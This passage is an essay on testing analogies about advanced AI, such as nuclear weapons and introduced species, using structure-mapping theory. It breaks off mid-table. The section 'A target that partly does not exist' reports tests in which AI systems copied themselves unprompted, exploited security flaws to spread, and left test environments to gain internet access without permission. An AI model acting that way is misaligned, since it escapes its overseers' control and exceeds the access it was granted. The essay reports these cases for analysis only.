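# Testing analogies from past technologies and events to advanced AI

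## What an argument by analogy about advanced AI claims

A person arguing by analogy observes that a less familiar case resembles a well-understood one and concludes that something true of the well-understood case is also true of the other. The method has had successes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes one. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that mice given the new compound meperidine curled their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might dull pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed his guess.

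People who try to foresee advanced AI rely heavily on arguments by analogy. Advanced AI covers systems that match or exceed human experts at most cognitive work, including systems that nobody has built yet and so nobody can observe. Archaeologists face a milder form of this problem, because they can at least examine the objects they want to explain. To explain odd marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots, they turned to present-day potters, who use such marks to tell whose pot is whose in a shared kiln. The makers of the ancient pots were long dead, so comparison may have been the only way to explain the marks.

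People debating advanced AI often compare it to nuclear weapons to argue that humans will keep control of it, or to introduced species to argue that they will lose control. A reader can test either argument by checking whether the causes of the past outcome have counterparts in the case of AI.

### The standard form

Suppose that Anna planted out her tomato seedlings in the middle of last April and lost them all within a week. Her neighbour Ben now plans to do the same in the middle of this April, and Anna tells him that his will die too. Her argument has the standard form:

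1. Anna's seedlings, planted out in mid-April, died within a week.
2. Ben's seedlings resemble Anna's in the relevant respects.
3. So Ben's seedlings, planted out in mid-April, will die within a week.

Anna's planting is the analogue, the known case that the argument starts from (philosophers often call it the source). Ben's planting is the target, the less known case that the conclusion is about. Dying within a week is the assigned predicate, the property or outcome that the argument transfers from the analogue to the target. An element is any object, property or relation listed in a description of a case, such as the seedlings, their tenderness or the frost that settled on their leaves.

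A disanalogy is a difference between the cases. It is critical when it removes or blocks something that helped to bring the outcome about. Frost killed Anna's seedlings, so if Ben puts a glass cover over his plants, that is a critical disanalogy because the glass keeps frost off. Ben's pots are also blue, while Anna's were brown, but that difference doesn't matter.

An analogy transfers only when its conclusion is true of the target for the same reasons as in the analogue. Suppose the nights stay mild and slugs eat Ben's seedlings by Thursday. Anna's prediction has come true, but her analogy has not transferred, because slugs rather than frost destroyed the plants. If Ben had believed her and bought a fleece to protect them from frost, he would still have lost them. A policy based on a past case can fail in the same way, even when the forecast behind it was right.

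Premise 2 needs the phrase "in the relevant respects", because without it the argument form permits absurd conclusions. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives an example. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. Counting similarities is therefore not enough to establish a conclusion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy. Someone has to judge which similarities are relevant, and the answer depends on the subject matter.

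Arguments of this form also differ greatly in how much they claim. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from water running through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Thomas Reid claimed far less in 1785. He noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabit them. Two later logicians disagreed about Reid's argument without disputing his facts. Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because it claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the features of other planets that might bear on life. Both considerations apply to AI, since "we should plan for this" needs much less support than "this will happen", but knowing little about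 advanced AI weakens the argument for either.

### Reasons, illustrations and metaphors

Many comparisons in the AI debate are illustrations or metaphors that only help the listener picture a claim that rests on other grounds. A comparison serves as a reason for the conclusion if removing it would leave the conclusion with less support.

*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) explicitly uses a comparison between AI and corporations as a reason for its conclusion. It argues that machine-learning systems and corporations both adapt and pursue some measure of success under constraints. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, outperformed older programs built from explicit rules at tasks that people perform by intuition. From this, LaCroix and Bengio conclude that broad legal principles may steer corporations towards the common good better than detailed rules do.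 Here AI is the analogue and the corporation is the target, which reverses the usual order. They state the conclusion, call it their "hypothetical analogy", and argue for the resemblance in its own section, so an opponent knows which premise to attack.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares advanced AI to a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. In a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in an online collection of arguments about AI, he concludes "That's scary", concedes that the logic is "very far from airtight" and says that he likes the "intuition pump". Listing ten differences between the chimpanzee-human case and the human-machine case would not refute him, because he bases only a weak claim on the analogy.

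A story can move from one use to the other. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, tells of sparrows that set out to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. He says nobody knows how the tale ends, so as he tells it, there is no outcome to transfer to AI. But readers supply the ending, and the essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* treats the parable as a proportion, in which sparrows stand to the owl as humans stand to artificial general intelligence. A proportion can be tested, and the essay concludes that this one may hold, but that many other pairs of species would serve as well, including pairs that benefit each other.

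The same shift happens in the press. The headline of Kluth (2026) is *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, but the summary beneath it mentions lessons to draw from Cold War thinking. A lesson is a conclusion, so anyone who draws one needs to supply premise 2.

Some comparisons shape how people think about a subject without anyone stating a conclusion. Nineteenth-century physicists who studied spectral lines, the separate colours of light that a glowing gas gives off, thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation. The phrase "Manhattan Project" may influence AI policy in a similar way. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a 2024 recommendation to the United States Congress for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and an energy secretary who in 2025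 called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". The name implies a rival, a government in charge and a finishing line, and people can use it without arguing for any of them. To test such a comparison, one must first write out the argument that its users leave unstated.

### The argument from nuclear weapons

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has won out over dozens of others, but the people who make it do not all use it to say the same thing about AI. In 2019, Bill Gates described AI and nuclear technology as "both promising and dangerous". Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Neither remark implies that anyone can control AI.

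Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, came closer to that claim. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recalls his testimony to the United States Senate in May 2023, in which he named the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for regulating technology. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has also held the agency up as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Both men were making a proposal about what governments should set up. The proposal makes sense only if such an agency could succeed with AI, and the nuclear precedent is there to support that assumption. Written out, the argument runs:

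1. Governments have controlled nuclear weapons: few states possess them, inspectors watch over civil nuclear material, and no state has used such a weapon in war since 1945.
2. Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that made this control possible.
3. So governments can control advanced AI by similar means.

Critics mostly attack premise 2. *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* (2026), from the Romanian news outlet Digi24, summarises a *Foreign Affairs* analysis which points out that inspectors can track and count the materials for a bomb, whereas anyone who holds an AI model can copy, move and adapt it. This disanalogy is plausibly a critical one. According to the same analysis, the comparison also overstates the success of the nuclear record, which casts doubt on premise 1. An argument by analogy can fail at either premise, so a test that looks only at the resemblance will miss a mistake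 about the analogue.

### The argument from introduced species

An introduced species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, to a region where it did not live before. The grey squirrel, which came to Britain from North America and displaced the native red squirrel over much of the country, is a familiar example. The argument runs:

1. Some introduced species have spread beyond human control in their new surroundings and displaced species that lived there before.
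2. Advanced AI resembles those introduced species in the respects that brought this about.
3. So advanced AI will spread beyond human control and displace humans.

Because of the word "some", premise 2 must be the stronger claim that advanced AI resembles the introductions that ended in displacement. Resembling introduced species in general is not enough.

Prominent writers tend to make similar comparisons, while journalists make this exact one. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, comes close to it in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). He argues that companies will keep the AI systems that gain influence and drop those that are easy to switch off, and that this selection puts humans on a path "toward being supplanted as the earth's dominant species".

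*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, discusses AI systems that could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment determines this. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares such systems with pests that grow resistant to pesticides and quotes his warning that they "will replace or at least dominate humans". TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, presents "like an invasive species" as a quotation, but none of the scientists quoted in the article uses the phrase.

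The argument from introduced species does not depend on intelligence, unlike the one Carlsmith uses, in which humans dominate other animals because they are cleverer and a cleverer machine would dominate humans. An introduced squirrel does not displace a native one by outwitting it. The institute's statement makes a similar point with the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. According to the statement, the danger is that a system that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert resources that people need to live.

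Some arguments about species rely on a general law rather than an analogy. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* disputes the suggestion that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who believes this is a general law can apply it directly to AI and use past cases only as evidence for the law. An opponent should look for exceptions to the law and need not compare cases element by element.

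### A target that partly does not exist

The AI systems of late 2026 write software and, when a user gives them a goal and access to a computer, carry out long chains of steps with little supervision. Some of their behavior bears directly on both arguments. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers through security flaws and copied themselves onto them. Digi24 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases in which advanced models left their test environments and gained internet access without permission, so far without large-scale damage.

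These are observations of existing systems, but the two arguments draw conclusions about advanced AI as a whole, which includes systems that do not exist yet. Claims about those systems are forecasts. For example, people can already copy a model's files, but the claim that future models will spread without human help is a prediction. A table that presents both claims as equally established obscures the weaker support for the prediction.

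A dispute from the summer of 2026 shows how much can depend on such a forecast. In a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry granted that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a grave threat, but thought the paper overstated how close it is. His title called evolvable AI "domesticated, not feral". Müller and colleagues replied that self-copying, although not yet a product of evolution, opens the way to it, and that nobody should speak confidently about the timescale. The two sides agree about what runaway evolution would mean but disagree about what AI will be like, so studying pests or bacteria more closely would not resolve their dispute.

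Boudry and Müller and colleagues also talked past each other over a comparison with the origin of COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had written of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. On their account, Boudry took this as a claim about how far the evolution of AI had already gone, when they meant only that the routes to disaster were known beforehand and that stricter rules could have restricted them. If they had named the predicate they were assigning to AI at the outset, Boudry would have had little to misread.

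### The steps of the test

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for each case. Each row contains corresponding elements, and each column shows how the elements of a single case are related. The test involves filling in such a table, pairing elements by the rules of structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of how people match the relations in one case with those in another.

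1. Write down the conclusion, with its assigned predicate, and choose the analogue.
2. List the elements of both cases, and mark which elements of the target are forecasts.
3. Pair the elements so that each has at most one counterpart and the relations between them match.
4. Identify the elements that helped to bring about the assigned predicate in the analogue.
5. Check that each of those elements has a counterpart in the target, standing in the same relations.
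6. Ask of every disanalogy whether it removes or blocks one of them.
7. Note each judgement of relevance on which the result depends, and see whether a different judgement would change it.
8. Have a second person check the table, and record the result with its reasons.

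## State the conclusion and choose the analogue

The first step is to write the conclusion as a claim that could turn out to be false. "AI is the new atom bomb" can't be shown to be false because it doesn't specify what the two have in common. "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are" sounds more definite but is also too vague, because the rules for pathogens range from hospital reporting forms to a treaty against germ weapons. In the discussion under *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, a forum post about how the two dangers differ, the writer rejects that claim because it ignores the specifics. He accepts a narrower one, that AI is concerning because its progress is exponential and COVID-19 taught people to intervene early. An opponent can dispute that claim, for example by arguing that AI's progress is slowing.

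Sam Altman's suggestion of an agency like the IAEA also needs to be restated as a testable claim, such as "By 2035, international inspectors will be able to catch any company that secretly trains a model above an agreed size." Readers may disagree with the year or the threshold, but they can all tell what would show the claim to be false.

It helps to replace AI with the analogue in the conclusion and check whether the sentence is still true. "International inspectors have been able to catch any state that secretly works on a bomb" is false, because the IAEA did not discover Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. An analogy can't support a conclusion about AI that is false of the analogue, so the conclusion has to be weakened to something like "will often be able to catch".

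In the argument from nuclear weapons, "control" refers both to the small number of states that have the weapons and to those states' restraint in using them since 1945. Someone who cites the absence of nuclear war as evidence that governments can stop AI from spreading has switched from one meaning to the other.

### Which nuclear history?

"Nuclear weapons" is too broad to serve as an analogue because it covers more than eighty years of history, in which some attempts at control failed and others largely succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. They use at least five different analogues, each of which supports a different conclusion.

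| Analogue | What happened | A conclusion that people draw about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery years, 1938 to 1945 | Physicists realised that a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project worked in secret, but Soviet spies obtained key information. | Developers cannot rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the end. |
| The Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. | Rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. |
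| The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the IAEA | Most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors in. | States can agree to limit the spread of dangerous AI and check that others comply. |
| Deterrence | Each superpower could destroy the other, and neither attacked. | Rival states can deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI. |
| Reactor safety rules | Regulators made operators show that certain risks stay below fixed limits. | Governments can demand the same of AI developers. |

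The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 were both attempts to get rival powers to accept limits, but they support opposite predictions. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz covers, think that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to secure American dominance. On their account, the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the weapons. Someone who cites only "nuclear weapons" can therefore pick the treaty to argue that rivals can agree on limits, or the plan to argue that they can't.

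A writer can specify an analogue by describing when it began and ended, who took part and what the outcome was, usually in three or four sentences. If the description has to include qualifiers such as "in some periods" or "in certain countries", the analogue is still too broad.

The description must also cover the part of the history relevant to the conclusion. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the consequences of AI and nuclear technology rather than their physics, since failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible. That comparison may support a call for caution, but it cannot support a claim that inspectors would succeed, because their success with nuclear material depended partly on the physics it leaves out.

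### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

Hatz found her 43 works by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web. She combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", scanned the titles, abstracts and introductions of the results, and checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear technology, its history or its governance, including the Cold War. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that only called for existing treaties or laws to cover particular uses, such as AI-enabled weapons.

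These inclusion rules suit a review of lessons, but they exclude critics who dismissed the whole comparison in general terms and recommended nothing. The 43 works are therefore not a representative sample of researchers' views on the comparison.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged colleagues to keep quiet about fission before any bomb existed, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme.
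- **International security and strategy.** Most of these authors decline to call competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civil uses. Stafford and colleagues combined features of arms races and patent races in one model, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model here, although most authors who discuss it also stress its limits. Baker is more hopeful than many about verification, provided that inspectors concentrate on physical inputs such as chips.
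- **Safety regulation within one country.** This is the newest group and a fairly optimistic one. Its authors study how regulators of nuclear power and aviation investigate accidents, assign liability and audit companies.

The choice of nuclear episode has changed over time. Early works often drew on the 1940s, when scientists worried about a weapon that did not yet exist, although some already applied nuclear strategy to military AI. More recent works frequently use the treaties, inspections and regulations of later decades. Hatz suggests that this shift reflects AI's rapid development, and warns that the most relevant analogue may change faster than researchers can study it. Anyone running the test should therefore also state which period of AI development they are comparing, because an analogue that suited a research project in 2015 may not suit a product that companies sell to millions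 of people.

Her central finding is that authors often use the comparison in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for superintelligence because their rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. Others look for cautionary lessons. Others use nuclear history to widen the range of policies people will discuss. For example, Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which makes a similar proposal for AI look less outlandish.

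The correspondence test applies only to claims that a conclusion about the past case also holds for AI. It does not apply to a concept used only to describe competition over AI, or to a story used only to get a bold proposal onto the agenda, so listing the differences between uranium and software does not refute either one.

The boundary is less tidy than Hatz's account suggests. Someone who borrows the concept of mutual destruction may go on to predict that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace between AI powers. If the evidence for this is that deterrence kept the peace in the Cold War, the prediction is a claim of transfer and needs testing. Some cautionary lessons are also claims of transfer. The warning that rivals will reject an unequal AI treaty because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan needs evidence that the causes match, just as a prediction of success would. By contrast,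 a researcher who concludes that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI because inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium has already compared the cases and found a mismatch.

### Barnett's objection and the replies

Some critics want people to argue from analogies much less. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that audiences constantly mistake analogies for arguments about AI risk, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. He thinks analogies give the impression of a specific, credible model of AI even when none exists.

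One of Barnett's examples comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young and still tear its keeper's face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He grants that the chimpanzee illustrates how an AI could turn out badly despite a careful upbringing, but he doesn't see it as evidence that this is likely. Someone who wanted to reassure the audience could use the retriever instead. Barnett would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself.

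Several readers replied that nobody can do without analogies, and some cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that people cannot think a single thought without them. A commenter under *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argued that listeners understand even the sentence "AI runs on computer chips" by recalling other things that run on chips. Another reader objected that Barnett's own essay, which says he expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society", brings in comforting associations with children. Barnett answered that he had been deliberately evocative in that passage and had not offered it as an argument.

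Barnett objects to using analogies as evidence but accepts using them to explain a concept. The critics may well be right about how people think, but that does not answer his objection.

Another reader's reply is more useful to someone running the test. It proposed treating analogies as weaker evidence than good models or uncontroversial sets of past cases, and letting anyone answer an analogy with a counter-analogy. After a brief exchange, the two sides should examine the relevant ways in which each comparison holds, which is often a first step towards a real model. Cotra's chimpanzee and Barnett's retriever show how this could work. People bred dogs over thousands of years to live with humans, whereas a hand-reared chimpanzee has the same inherited dispositions as a wild one. Comparing the two raises the question of whether training shapes an AI system's dispositions as deeply as breeding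 shaped the dog's, or only changes its outward behaviour. Researchers can investigate that by studying AI systems, without relying on either analogy.

It also makes little sense to ask which animal is the better analogue in general. In the discussion of the biorisk post, the commenter wrote that he and the post's writer are extremely similar if the subject is the heart and blood vessels, and probably quite different if the subject is films. The writer replied that people in practice draw such comparisons carelessly. He may be right, but that is a reason to state the conclusion before choosing the analogue.

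### Choosing only the cases that fit

Catalogues of analogies can help a person who has thought of only one to find others. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which he wrote for the Institute for Law & AI. He groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) dates his catalogue to 2023 and describes newer catalogues, including a taxonomy that Michelangelo Conoscenti based on conversations with language models.

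Maas's catalogue uses nuclear weapons as the example of a "critical strategic asset", a comparison that draws policymakers' attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. Comparing AI with electricity draws their attention to widespread use and the distribution of gains. The catalogue includes "organism" and "evolutionary process", but not introduced species. Maas warns that choosing one metaphor hides that several are always available. He suggests asking which other metaphors could have described the same feature of AI, and which features the chosen one conceals.

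Most of the 55 entries cannot serve as analogues as they stand. "Software" and "black box" are not past events with outcomes, and contact with aliens has never happened. The entries that refer to past events can support opposite forecasts. A speaker could reassure workers by citing electrification, when factories changed their source of power without much fear of mass unemployment, or alarm them by citing the first Industrial Revolution, when many labourers lost their work and real wages stagnated for decades. Even an accurate description of one case can mislead the audience if the speaker leaves out the other.

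Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* shows the same problem on a larger scale. The essay pairs thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, with dozens of past cases, from Cortés in Mexico to rabbits in Australia. Nearly all of the cases ended badly. For example, Miller illustrates the risk of hired power turning on its employer with the Praetorian Guard, which murdered one Roman emperor and auctioned off the throne, and the Mamluks, slave soldiers who replaced the Egyptian dynasty that had bought them.

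Miller wants to show that worries about superintelligence follow patterns that have already caused serious harm, and one real case for each risk is enough to show that. But he also concludes that superintelligence poses "a significant risk of catastrophe", and a list of disasters cannot show how often such situations end in disaster. A commenter made this objection, pointing out that life flourishes despite cancer and parasites, and that most governments are not controlled by their own national guards. Someone replied, agreeing that the essay would have been stronger with some examples of successful defences.

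One-sided selection also spoils the search for causes, which is the main part of the test. Someone who studied only Miller's treacherous soldiers might conclude that guards turn on their employers because they have weapons and are close to the ruler, since all of these soldiers were armed and many were stationed near him. But the Pope's Swiss Guard was also armed and close to its ruler, and most of its men died defending him during the sack of Rome in 1527. Weapons and closeness may have been necessary for the betrayals, but they cannot have been sufficient. Someone who compares loyal guards with disloyal ones can look for what differed, such as whether the soldiers were paid. Carthage's mercenaries, another of Miller's cases, rebelled after the city delayed and cut their wages.

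A single case can support different conclusions depending on where the writer ends the story. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave infantry, gave disciplined service for generations. They later mutinied over pay, blocked reforms and killed Sultan Osman II, and in 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps. The case is an example of loyal service if the story ends before the mutinies, a takeover from within if it ends before 1826, and a ruler regaining control if it includes the corps's destruction.

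Familiar cases also need checking. Miller repeats the story that Soviet factories with production targets in tons made a few huge, useless nails. A commenter traced it to a cartoon that the satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed in 1954. Another reader supplied a real example of the same problem. The party leader of the Ryazan region had almost all the cattle slaughtered to meet a promise about meat production.

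### How to find a case with the opposite outcome

A tester can guard against one-sided selection by finding at least one case that began like the analogue and ended differently.

1. Describe how the analogue began, without saying how it ended. For the Mamluks this might be "a ruler relies on soldiers who could overpower him".
2. Find a list that somebody compiled without regard to outcomes, such as a register of treaties or a record of all the plants that people brought to an island. Pick out the entries that match the description.
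3. Look earlier and later in the history of the analogue itself, as with the Janissaries.
4. Ask someone who rejects the conclusion which case they would choose.
5. Check in a reliable history that each case happened and ended as people say it did.
6. Keep the opposite case that began most like the analogue, and take both through the remaining steps. Note which other cases came up and why they were dropped.

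A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing exists. People write much more about mutinies than about guards who did their job for forty years and retired, so it helps to record where the tester looked. Estimating how often each outcome occurs is a separate task, and the result depends heavily on which cases are included.

For nuclear weapons, the search for similar cases has to go beyond nuclear history because there has been only one nuclear age, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in their study. The starting description might be "states promise by treaty to do without a weapon whose ingredients also have civil uses". The Biological Weapons Convention fits this description. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 but secretly went on making biological weapons for years. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention has no inspectorate. One pair of cases cannot prove that inspection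 made the difference, since germs are also easier to hide than uranium plants. But the comparison suggests two possible causes to examine, which a second successful treaty might not have revealed.

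## Align the two cases element by element

After stating the conclusion and choosing the analogue, the tester lists the elements of both cases and pairs them. The pairing rules come from structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983).

Gentner began with comparisons in which the number of shared features makes no difference. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, and it doesn't matter whether both are also cylindrical. Likewise, the ratio 3:6 matches 200:400 as well as it matches 2:4, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

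### What to list

Gentner's theory distinguishes four kinds of element. Anna's frozen tomato seedlings supply an example of each:

| Kind of element | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Anything that the description treats as a whole | seedlings, frost |
| Attribute | A statement about one object | TENDER(seedlings) |
| Relation | A statement that links two or more objects | SETTLES-ON(frost, seedlings) |
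| Higher-order relation | A statement that links other statements | CAUSE[SETTLES-ON(frost, seedlings), DIE(seedlings)] |

The word in capitals names the attribute or relation, and the brackets hold its arguments, which are the things it applies to. Their order matters because it shows that the frost settles on the seedlings and not the reverse. An object can also be part of a thing or a group of things. Gentner's examples include a rabbit, a rabbit's ear and a herd of rabbits.

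Some attributes imply a comparison. Calling a star large means that it is large for a star, but Gentner still counts this as an attribute because the average star is not part of the case. "The sun is larger than the planet" is a relation because both objects are part of the case, the solar system. A tester should watch for this difference, because "the agency is weaker than the states it inspects" might explain why an inspection failed, while "the inspection agency is weak" describes only the agency.

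### How to pair

Gentner and Forbus (2025) review four decades of work on the theory and illustrate its constraints with two sentences, "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky." In the notation, these are CHASE(Fido, Fluffy) and CHASE(Fluffy, Squeaky).

Parallel connectivity means that if two relations correspond, the arguments in matching roles must correspond too. Fido therefore pairs with Fluffy as the chaser, and Fluffy pairs with Squeaky as the animal being chased. One-to-one correspondence means that each element has at most one counterpart, so Fluffy can't also be paired with herself, even though she is the same animal in both sentences.

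The one-to-one rule prevents an analogy from supporting two different inferences from the same fact. Suppose that Fluffy hid because Fido was after her. By analogy, Squeaky may have hidden from Fluffy. But if Fluffy were also her own counterpart, the analogy would suggest just as strongly that Fluffy hid while she was chasing Squeaky. In 1983, Gentner described one-to-one pairing as usual in explanatory analogies but allowed exceptions. Anyone testing an argument should still insist on it, because a conclusion with two readings cannot be checked.

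The relations must also match. When the verbs differ, people often look for a more abstract one that covers both. In Gentner and Forbus's example, Fido races around after Fluffy and Mary repeatedly texts Fred, and "pursues" covers both. This is legitimate, but it also makes cheating easy, because almost any two cases match if the tester replaces enough verbs with "affects". The table should therefore keep the original verb next to its replacement.

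Systematicity is a preference for matching connected systems of relations over isolated relations. Gentner's example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet. The difference in mass is connected to attraction and orbit, because if the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it. The difference in temperature isn't connected to the rest of the system. People who understand the comparison therefore conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter.

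### How a program does it

A computer program, the structure-mapping engine, follows these rules mechanically. A tester can work without it, but its steps show where a pairing done by hand can go wrong. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) demonstrates the program on a comparison between water flow and heat flow. Water flows from a beaker through a pipe into a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. Heat flows from hot coffee along a metal bar into an ice cube. The description of the heat flow includes the fact that the coffee is warmer than the ice, but not that this causes the flow.

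1. **Find local matches.** The program pairs statements that use the same relation, and then pairs their arguments, without checking whether all these pairings are compatible. The beaker has both a higher pressure and a larger diameter than the vial, so the program pairs each of these comparisons with the single comparison of temperatures. It can do so because the theory lets different quantities, such as pressure and temperature, stand in for each other. It also pairs water with heat, because both flow, and water with coffee, because both are liquids. This example produces 14 pairings.
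2. **Remove inconsistent matches.** The program discards any pairing of statements whose arguments cannot be paired. It also marks pairings that exclude each other. Water cannot correspond to both heat and coffee, so those two pairings may not appear in the same mapping.
3. **Merge the rest into whole mappings.** The 1989 program built every consistent mapping to which nothing more could be added. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, describe a faster version that starts from the highest-scoring cluster of matches and adds whatever is consistent with it. By default it returns at most three mappings, all scoring within 20% of the best. This shortcut does not guarantee that the program finds the best mapping.
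4. **Score the mappings.** Each pairing of statements passes 80% of its weight down to the pairings of their arguments. Objects that take part in a deep system of relations therefore score more than objects that share only an attribute.
5. **Draw candidate inferences.** The program looks for statements in the analogue that connect to the matched part but have no counterpart in the target. It copies them across, replacing each object with its counterpart.

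In the demonstration, which used a setting that also counts shared attributes, the program returned three mappings:

| What the mapping matches | Paired objects | Score | Candidate inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure with temperature, and the two flows | beaker and coffee, vial and ice cube, water and heat, pipe and bar | 6.99 | The difference in temperature causes the heat to flow |
| Diameter with temperature | beaker and coffee, vial and ice cube | 3.94 | None |
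| Being liquid and having a flat top | water and coffee | 2.44 | None |

The winning inference is correct, although the program contains no physics. The program found a CAUSE relation in the description of the water, linking two statements that both had counterparts in the description of the heat, and added the missing relation there. It did not infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube, because nothing connected the diameters to the rest of the winning mapping.

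### The umbrella and the Voting Rights Act

The same procedure works on a political argument. The Voting Rights Act required some American states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that selected those places, which left the requirement without effect. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed, and Gentner and Forbus quote her comparison of the decision to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

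They discuss the example in prose. In the notation, it might look like this:

| Row | Umbrella (analogue) | Voting Rights Act (target) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CONTINUE(rain) | CONTINUE(attempts to discriminate) |
| 2 | BLOCK(umbrella, rain) | BLOCK(approval rule, attempts to discriminate) |
| 3 | LOW(wetness) | LOW(discrimination) |
| 4 | CAUSE[row 2, row 3] | CAUSE[row 2, row 3] |
| 5 | DISCARD(walker, umbrella) | DISCARD(Court, approval rule) |
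| 6 | REASON-FOR[row 3, row 5] | REASON-FOR[row 3, row 5] |
| 7 | IMPLY[rows 1, 4 and 6, MISTAKE(row 5)] | to be inferred |

In row 4, the walker is dry because of the umbrella, and in row 6, being dry is the walker's reason for throwing it away. Each object has one counterpart throughout. The umbrella, for example, corresponds to the approval rule in both row 2 and row 5.

Gentner's first rule is to discard attributes. The table still includes the attributes "the rain continues" and "wetness is low" because the higher-order relations refer to them. It leaves out the umbrella's colour because no other statement depends on it.

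Row 7 has no counterpart in the target, but everything it refers to has one. The candidate inference is therefore that discarding the approval rule was a mistake, as Ginsburg argued, with "being a mistake" as the assigned predicate.

### Breaking the pairing on purpose

The table leaves out who suffers. Adding it seems harmless:

| Row | Umbrella (analogue) | Voting Rights Act (target) |
|---|---|---|
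| 8 | SUFFER-FROM(walker, wetness) | SUFFER-FROM(minority voters, discrimination) |

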